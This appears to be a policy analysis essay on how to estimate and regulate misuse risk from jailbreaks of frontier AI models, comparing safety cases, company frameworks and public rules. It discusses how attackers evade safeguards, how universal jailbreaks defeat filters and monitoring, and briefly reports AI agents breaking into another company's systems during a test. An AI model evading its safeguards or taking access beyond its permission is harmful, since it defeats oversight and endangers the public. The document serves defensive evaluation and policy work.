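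The safeguards reduce risk because nine in ten attackers give up by day 90. Anyone who lasts that long finds the model as useful as it would be without safeguards, so the estimate depends heavily on attackers' patience. If evasion took 25 days instead of 60, attackers would need 55 days in total. Half of them would last that long, so the risk would rise fivefold to 0.5D. If evasion took 85 days, the risk would stay at 0.1D, because nobody in this example gives up between day 90 and day 115. Real attackers won't fall into three distinct groups, but a developer could still spend a great deal on extra robustness that deters hardly anyone.

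Using the red team's average evasion time can also hide most of the risk. Suppose a third of attackers find a universal jailbreak immediately and the rest need 90 days to evade the safeguards. The average is 60 days. But the first group faces no delay, and the others reach the 5 percent point on day 120, so the risk is 0.4D, four times the estimate based on the average. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by treating E(r) as a random variable, but a developer that enters a single number loses that protection.

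### What the calculation assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false. They say a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk, but this is hard to do.

One assumption is that releasing the model doesn't change the number of attempts. People who would never have tried before might try once a capable model is available. If the release doubles the attempts to 40, the risk with the safeguarded model is 0.2D, the background risk is still 0.02D, and the uplift is 0.18D. A developer who used 40 attempts both with and without the model, to be cautious, would understate the uplift as 0.16D, because the background risk would double too. A conservative estimate uses the higher number only for the case with the model.

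In the uplift model, the AI model also affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This assumption fits cyberattacks poorly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. Across the scenarios, the increase came from more attackers, more attempts, better chances of success and greater damage per attack, and no single factor dominated. Applying the uplift model to cyberattacks with a and D held constant would miss part of the increase.

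Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not the model has safeguards. In practice, they can look elsewhere for whatever the model refuses to give them. If textbooks contain half of the 60 answers in the worked case, and looking them up takes no longer than asking the model, evading the safeguards takes 30 days instead of 60. Attackers then reach the 5 percent point on day 60, when half of them are still trying, and the risk is again 0.5D.

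Finally, the calculation treats attempts as independent, although attackers who share a jailbreak tend to succeed together. If, in one year out of ten, a universal jailbreak circulates all year and nobody fixes it, the average yearly risk is 0.19D, and more than half of it comes from the bad year. A developer that tested its safeguards during an ordinary year would estimate 0.1D.

### When safeguards collapse after release

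A universal jailbreak that takes no effort to use sets E(r) to zero. The safeguarded model then has the same success curve as the unsafeguarded one, and the yearly risk in the worked case eventually rises from 0.1D to 1.0D. A test before release can't rule this out, so the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example tests continuously and updates its risk estimate with the new results. If risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to act.

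To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards stop working on a chosen date. Attackers start at random times, and those who have already started when the safeguards fail keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. Averaged over many runs, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The researchers conclude that a developer with a one-month policy could act in time, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

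The three months also have to cover the time it takes to notice the jailbreak, because the one-month limit starts only when the developer sees the risk rising. A developer that learns of the jailbreak after ten weeks, perhaps because only a small group shared it, has too little time left.

The three-month delay also comes from the researchers' example settings. In the worked case, risk rises much sooner. Before the jailbreak, each day of useful work required two more days of evasion, so attackers who had already started advance three times as fast after it. The table's figures are based on the assumption that evasion took the same effort throughout.

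| Time since the jailbreak | Attackers reaching the 5 percent point | Yearly rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before it appears | The most patient tenth, 90 days after they start | 0.1D |
| Days 0 to 15 | The most patient tenth, three times as often as before | 0.3D |
| Days 15 to 30 | The most patient tenth, joined by people willing to spend 60 days | 1.5D |
| After day 30 | Everyone, 30 days after they start | 1.0D |

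The rate overshoots its final level because people who had been making slow progress for weeks finish at about the same time. If the threshold were 0.5D, risk would cross it on day 15, and a developer that took a month to respond would be two weeks late.

The expected harm during that month would still be only about 0.07D, because the high yearly rate would last for just 30 days. The developer might stay below a threshold that limits total harm for a calendar year, but it would already have exceeded one that limits the current rate. A developer should specify in advance which kind of threshold it means. Some of the extra harm would come after the month ended, because fixing the flaw doesn't take back the answers that attackers already have.

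Jailbreaks may be too rare in testing to show how quickly a developer can patch them. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak the red team finds, giving the variations to different red team members, and measuring how well patching works against each. They also recommend response drills before release. Drills would test how engineers respond, but not whether executives would withdraw a profitable product because of an uncertain calculation. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but it did so under a government order.

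### Attacks that need few answers or little time

The worked case depends on the attacker needing 60 answers. If an attack instead took four answers and two days of work, evading the safeguards would still take one day per answer, bringing the total to six days. Everyone in the example is willing to spend six days, so safeguards of the same strength would prevent no attacks.

Continuous testing doesn't help much against fast attacks either. Once the safeguards collapsed, attackers would finish and cause harm before the developer completed a one-month correction. Clymer and colleagues exclude these attacks by defining an attempt as more than two weeks of work, and leave them as an open question.

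Cyberattacks are the pressing example, because GPT-6 Astra can finish a simulated intrusion in a single run. For this kind of harm, a developer has to stop the first successful request, check users before giving them access, or withhold the capability. Society can also prepare for attacks that get through, for example by finding and fixing flaws in hospitals' or power companies' software. In the uplift model, these fixes would reduce the damage D or the chance of success, but they wouldn't make the AI model harder to jailbreak.

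### The safety case, claim by claim

The safety case's main claim is that the safeguarded AI model adds no more than a stated amount of expected large-scale harm. The table simplifies the supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the hypothetical example | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model could push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one known path | Experts' reading of capability tests | Skilled attackers, or a path nobody considered |
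| The developer corrects problems within a month | Its written policies | Late detection, or reluctance to withdraw a product |
| The request set represents what attackers need | Experts' judgement | Among the weakest: a shorter route may exist |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones | Only the patching schedule differs, and experts judge the difference harmless | Later changes to the product |
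| Red-teamers are at least as able as individual attackers, and as well equipped and motivated | Their record, pay, resources and lack of company shares | Among the weakest: the public includes people unlike them |
| The AI model behaves in the test as it does in use | Experts' argument that it can't reliably fake good behaviour | More capable future models |
| The cost of getting round bans is not overstated | A separate test, adjusted for illegal methods | Cheap stolen accounts |
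| The uplift model's inputs and assumptions don't understate risk, now or after a collapse | Experts' judgement | Among the weakest: little data exists to check it |
| Estimated risk, projected a month ahead, is below the threshold | The calculation | Any error above |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments, and no outsider likely to be able and willing to remove them | A change of company policy |

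The argument depends on most of these claims being true at once. If each of the ten had a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 60 percent. A false claim would not necessarily make the product dangerous, since caution elsewhere may make up for it, but the argument would no longer prove its conclusion.

The claim about red-teamers compares them only with individual novices on average, and it is probably true of a well-paid team of specialists. But anyone can attack a released model, and a novice can use a method that the best attacker in the world found. Having the red team watch forums and black markets helps only with methods that appear there. OpenAI's very large search for bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol still missed universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found.

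A mistake in the request set can be just as serious. If experts think an attack takes 60 answers but a clever biologist could do it with 20, attackers in the worked case need 10 days of work and 20 days of evasion. All of them then reach the 5 percent point by day 30, and the risk is 1.0D, as high as with no safeguards. The estimate would be too low by a factor of ten even if the red team's results were accurate.

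Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn against relying on a safety case that is sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute expects that other developers will need to adapt the approach. The institute's staff helped write Clymer and colleagues' paper, so this is not an independent opinion.

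### How little is known about the inputs

Experts have to estimate a novice's chance of success without an AI model (p_none) and with one (p_pre). The best evidence comes from the randomized laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to learn tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

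Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that the models made people less likely to succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

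Before the results were known, specialists and forecasters with good records predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. With 20 attackers a year, the predicted rates would give an uplift of 3.0D, while the observed rates would give slightly less than zero. Completing harmless laboratory tasks is not the same as carrying out an attack, but a developer's experts would have to make the same kind of forecast, usually without trial results to check it against.

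Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat a result like this as evidence of safety unless an equivalence test rules out any effect large enough to matter. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold improvement, and the trial's interval lies below that. The results are therefore evidence against very large gains for the average novice using mid-2025 models, but they don't settle whether those models doubled a novice's odds of success.

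Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. More of them might have finished in a longer trial, which matters for a risk estimate that depends mainly on patient attackers.

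The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants worked in a stocked laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the success rates are probably too high for a novice working alone. But participants couldn't study outside the sessions and had none of the specialized software that an attacker might add to a model, which affects the estimate in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

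The models helped so little partly because they made mistakes. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and also found frequent wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments for a task. They report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If bad advice held participants back as much as poor manual skill did, newer models may help novices considerably more. In that case, an expert who based p_pre on the 2025 results alone would underestimate it.

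No comparable laboratory trial of a newer model appears to have been completed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the company's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. Reflection did run a small trial in which novices only wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either its model Beam or Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the small sample and one extreme result, both of which it cites as limitations, are reasons to leave the question open.

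One larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without an AI model. Specialists who didn't know which group had written a plan scored each step, including its chance of success. The study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. Scores from such studies are close to the inputs the uplift model requires, but they are experts' opinions of written plans. When Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology, those with AI were more than three times as accurate as those without it, a much larger benefit than anyone has found in the laboratory.

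### Later models of misuse risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) applies a similar calculation to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It also uses a single multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's service, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open weights.

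They estimate that public access to a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion without AI. About 73 percent of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing. The estimate includes no benefit from defenders' use of AI. If defenders could prevent three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the increase would fall to about $31 billion.

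To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of its level under public release. The safeguards in the worked case left about 8 percent of the uplift from a model with no safeguards, so they would probably fall well short. Clymer and colleagues derive the multiplier from a red team's results, but Anterola and colleagues chose their multipliers themselves, without citing data. They call for replacing these with figures from audits of jailbreak resistance, identity checks and stolen accounts. They make a firm claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion even if the baseline cost of cybercrime is $100 billion.

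The calculation also gives only single values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which Anterola and colleagues build on, has experts give a range for each input. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible risks. The team postponed this step, which would show how uncertain the experts are but couldn't correct a mistake they all share. Even among the nine earlier cyber scenarios, only one has uplift estimates that human experts validated.

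Anterola and colleagues divide a biological weapons attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage together. They give no figure for expected harm. A model that helps only with planning therefore can't add much to the chance of a successful attack while the laboratory stages remain difficult. If planning succeeds half the time and each of three laboratory stages succeeds 10 percent of the time, the chance of completing all four is 0.05 percent. Perfect help with planning would only double that chance, but doubling the chance of success at each laboratory stage would multiply it by eight.

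Treating each stage as a single obstacle can understate the risk, because an attacker may have several ways past it. If there are three independent ways to obtain an agent, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent. Anterola and colleagues also point out that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening the physical barriers, so a low estimate for those stages may not stay accurate.

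Their most serious objection is that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate of how often people try, how often they succeed, or how much damage they do. This applies to any calculation of this kind for biology, including that of Clymer and colleagues. Unlike forecasters of ransomware costs, who eventually learn the actual losses, forecasters of bioterrorism may never discover their errors, or may discover them too late.

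Clymer and colleagues handle uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the caution compounds. If a developer doubles the number of attempts, the damage, the chance of success and the share of patient attackers in the worked case, its estimate with safeguards rises from 0.1D to 1.6D, which is more than the original estimate without safeguards. A developer that gets such a result will be tempted to make one input after another less cautious until the total falls below the threshold. It could guard against this by having outside experts set the inputs, and publishing them, before the red team reports.

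## What developers and governments require

A test may show that a skilled attacker needs 150 hours to break a model's safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on the standard the developer has to meet. GovAI points out that developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. People have proposed or applied at least five standards, and these can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

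### Five verdicts on one model

Suppose a company wants to release Model M, which can help novices make a biological weapon. The company estimates that the model would add 200 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 8 with them, and its limit is 10. Ten specialists each spent 200 hours attacking the safeguards, and one of them found a universal jailbreak after 150 hours. None of 1,500 well-known attacks worked. Once jailbroken, the model completes 90 of 100 dangerous test tasks, while the best free model completes 40.

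| Standard | Question for Model M | Verdict | A change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm below a threshold | Is 8 less than 10? | Release | Experts double their estimate of the number of attackers |
| No universal jailbreak within a stated effort | Did anyone find one within 200 hours? | Don't release | The company sets the effort at 100 hours |
| Resistance to a fixed list of known attacks | Does any of the 1,500 work? | Release | Someone adds the new jailbreak to the list |
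| No material addition to what other tools give | Is 90 much more than 40? | Don't release | Another company publishes a free model that completes 88 |
| Withdrawal on any serious known bypass | Does the universal jailbreak still work? | Withhold | The company fixes it |

The limit on expected harm comes from Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a looser commitment to measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The limit on expected harm is the only one of the five standards that directly concerns how many people would die. It is also the hardest to check, because the figure of 8 deaths depends on guesses about how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will keep trying.

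Outsiders can check a stated amount of effort more easily, but the same 200 hours would apply no matter how many people a model could kill. A fixed list has the same weakness. Anthropic relied on the comparison with other tools when it defended Claude Fable 5, and the US government came close to applying the withdrawal standard when it restricted that model.

A strict withdrawal rule would keep many models off the market. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its tests, so OpenAI might never have released Sol under such a rule. The rule would also discourage testing, because companies that don't hire red teams will know of fewer bypasses.

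Expected harm seems the best basis for the final decision, because using the other standards can mean approving a very dangerous model or blocking a harmless one. A fixed list or a stated effort works better as an early check, because a company can't dispute a working jailbreak, whereas it can lower its estimate of the number of attackers until the expected harm falls below the limit.

### The policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

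Most standards now in force are ones that companies wrote for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. When *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared such policies, twelve companies had published one.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

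One recommendation covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Developers of such models should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". They can restrict what the model does, detect misuse quickly and act on it, or do both, but they need a strong case that the measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

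A jailbreak that rarely works, or that the developer patches within a day, probably wouldn't defeat that case. Model M's jailbreak is harder to judge. Only one of ten specialists found it, after 150 hours, which may count as difficult, but once found it might work reliably for months. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours count as difficult, so the company behind Model M and its critics could cite the same sentence to argue for and against release.

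In its own, more concrete plan, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, together with red-teaming, bounties and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from some filters. Monitoring and identity checks can therefore support Anthropic's case. But "at least as robust" can mean either that the filter is as strong as the original or that it holds attackers off for as many hours. If attackers become twice as fast, an unchanged filter will hold them off for half as long, so a company has to keep improving its filters to meet the second standard.

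The recommended standard is higher for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse. Even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. A test designed around a novice with $30,000, like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, would not meet this standard.

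For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This goal is ambitious because the public has more ideas than any hired team. Anthropic could measure progress by having both groups attack the same safeguards for the same period, but if bounty participants withheld their best discoveries, the internal team would look better than it is.

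None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so the policy sets no level of robustness for the cyber safeguards that the public release of Fable 5 depended on.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when it adds little to that risk, which prevents it from presenting its small contribution as evidence of safety.

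The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to write a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's Critical Capability Levels for misuse. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. A safety case can draw on monitoring and identity checks as well as refusals, as Clymer and colleagues' example does. The company again decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, although the stress tests that Shah and colleagues propose would at least have the red team test the case's main assumptions.

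### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI releases it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

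The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. They then write a Safeguards Report covering the possible routes to harm, the evidence for each safeguard and the remaining risk. But the framework gives no rule for combining those results, so two groups of reviewers could read the same report and reach different decisions.

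OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim about malicious users: that they can't get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access to the help won't misuse it. Monitoring and identity checks therefore count fully as safeguards. If Model M's company could show that it bans attackers long before they finish their work, OpenAI's framework might permit release despite the universal jailbreak.

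A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions. Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and high-quality testing is available.

OpenAI also stopped repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it calls a "flawed approach", and now assesses each safeguard separately. This makes sense because a capability test with refusals switched on shows how the model responds to plain requests, and attackers disguise their requests. But OpenAI still needs to attack all the safeguards together.

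OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming can show that a bypass exists, but not how quickly staff would respond to it, so Clymer and colleagues recommend drills. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, its framework requires it to check the information and review the safeguards. The framework sets no deadline for this, so the company could comply while a jailbreak remained available for months.

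OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If OpenAI's safeguards took 200 hours to break and the other developer's took 20, the requirement to stay stronger would alone allow OpenAI to drop to 21 hours, so the judgement about overall risk provides most of the protection against a race to the bottom.

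OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some dangerous capabilities against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed baseline shows the total gain from a series of small improvements. But both companies can still consider competitors' current models when they decide what safeguards to require or whether to proceed, so those decisions can depend on a moving baseline.

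### What the Critical level required of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also required sufficient safeguards during the development of Critical models, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

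On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI had also found that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) and was preparing a new version of the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

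OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and released it that month. Along with the decision, the company described the safeguards it considered necessary for critical capabilities, so it wrote the standard for Astra at about the time it needed to apply it. The 2025 framework had required OpenAI to stop until it had a standard, but did not specify how strong the standard had to be. OpenAI could have ended the halt by requiring safeguards to resist bypass attempts for ten hours or for 10,000.

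Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody in early 2025 knew what the first Critical model would be able to do. But OpenAI could have settled part of the procedure in advance, for example by requiring outside experts to approve the new standard before anyone applied it to a model that was ready for sale.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to release, including monitoring of models in use and measures that block harmful use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring covers most internal and external uses. For any external use that isn't monitored, OpenAI can't argue that monitors will catch an attacker, so it has to show either that the model resists jailbreaks or that the customer is trustworthy.

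### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The companies' policies all leave the required strength of safeguards to judgement. Timm and colleagues took a different approach in the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0 (July 2026). They argue that it is difficult to decide how robust a model should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point, and that it is much easier to say that a developer should use known defences against attacks that anyone can find.

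The standard covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, such that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational compliance". The jailbreaks are the techniques on FAR.AI's list and combinations of them. Of the 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 add something to make the model more likely to comply, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

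A developer can pass using only methods that other companies have described publicly and already use in their products. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the user's input, the model's reasoning and its answer, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Developers should also test combinations of attacks, because a safeguard that blocks two techniques separately may fail when someone uses them together.

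Timm and colleagues call the standard a floor because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A failure shows that the model lacks protection its developer could have copied from a competitor. Version 1.0 leaves attacks that adapt to the model's answers, such as AISI's on GPT-5.6 Sol, to later versions.

The floor also depends on how FAR.AI defines "reliably." Under its 75 percent cutoff for a universal jailbreak, an attack that got answers to 70 percent of requests about chemical weapons wouldn't count, though few people would call the safeguards adequate. A 50 percent cutoff would be stricter, but it would make the result more sensitive to grading mistakes.

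FAR.AI's standard gives little credit for monitoring and bans, because its tests measure whether the model gives a harmful answer, not whether the developer notices afterwards. A company with mediocre filters and excellent monitoring could therefore fail it while satisfying OpenAI's framework. This could be unfair to the company in the case of biological weapons, where an attacker may need hundreds of answers. For a cyberattack that a model can finish in one session, it seems right to give little credit for detection after the damage.

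The standard is based on what several developers already do, so they can't reasonably call it impossible to meet. But a standard based on common practice may fall far short of what a dangerous model needs, since every company's safeguards could be weak. FAR.AI plans to update the list as attacks, defences and models change, so a developer that passes Version 1.0 could fail a later version without changing its model.

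### Public rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Companies can help show that they comply by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could. They must also use safeguards that withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, and check whether people can bypass those safeguards.

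Under the Code, each company defines the level of risk it will accept and has to justify its choice. The Code doesn't set a number of hours that safeguards must last, so a company could use any of several standards for Model M, as long as it could defend the choice to the regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document for developers based mainly on the Code, though METR cautions that it may not follow the Code in full.

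Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models may matter more than the fines, because it lets the Commission check a developer's results independently.

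Official guidance in Britain and the United States is less forceful. AISI offers its principles for evaluating safeguards as a proposal to developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-1, in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers measure the risk of misuse, make sure they have managed it before release, and respond to misuse afterwards.

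A US federal order deals with government access to models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Early access lets developers fix what testers find before the public can use the model. But AISI had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released the model even though AISI expected further testing to find more jailbreaks. Government testers can only advise unless a rule sets out which results should delay a release.

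Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether the outcome was safe. A company with weak safeguards could pass that kind of audit if it had documented them properly. An auditor who also hired a red team could find out whether the safeguards worked.

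Companies may also address these laws outside their best-known policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes frontier safety laws into account, and Anthropic covers requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Someone who reads only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can therefore misjudge what the law requires of that company.

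### What outsiders can check

A published report lets outsiders check whether a company's reasoning is consistent, but usually not whether its measurements are right. For example, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which others could use to train a copy. The average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Outsiders can't repeat the test because it was internal. They also can't tell how much the new safeguards contributed to the drop, because the model changed too.

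Developers have good reason to withhold attack details, because anyone can use a published bypass, sometimes on several companies' models. For two successful attacks, FAR.AI published the harmful request and a shortened version of the model's answers, but not the bypass. It gave the unredacted transcripts to the affected companies privately.

A developer can publish the results of jailbreak testing without revealing the techniques used. It could report how many people attacked the model, how long they worked, what access they had, how many universal jailbreaks they found and how quickly it fixed each one. Attackers would learn little from these details except which model was easiest to break, and FAR.AI's public ranking already gives them some idea of that. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gave some of these details, but not the number of jailbreaks that its private red teams found.

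OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its capability tests, its reasons for a release and information about the safeguards of models above the High threshold, though it may shorten or redact what it publishes. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discloses each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, so more people can object if the public version is misleading, but none of them are independent of the company.

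Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions for themselves. A model could be dangerous in biology without crossing that threshold. Anthropic partly closed this gap in April 2026 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review, though the review may be private.

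In a full review, reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. They can also say whether they agree with the redactions and whether the missing material affects any of their disagreements with Anthropic.

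OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to internal material such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. The initial work examines how models behave during training and internal use, so it won't show how well OpenAI's safeguards stop dangerous users.

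Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI, described in thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, could still serve as a model for safeguard tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned only from talking to employees if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

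Researchers without an agreement can test the public product and publish what they find, as FAR.AI did with several companies' models. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. The company can't easily distinguish an honest tester from an attacker by their requests, so it has reason to ban both. It could instead register independent testers, verify their identities and promise not to close their accounts for agreed tests. Their tests would then no longer show how well bans work, and some testers would object to needing permission from the company they want to criticize. The company should therefore have no say over what they publish, though it could delay publication briefly to fix a dangerous flaw.
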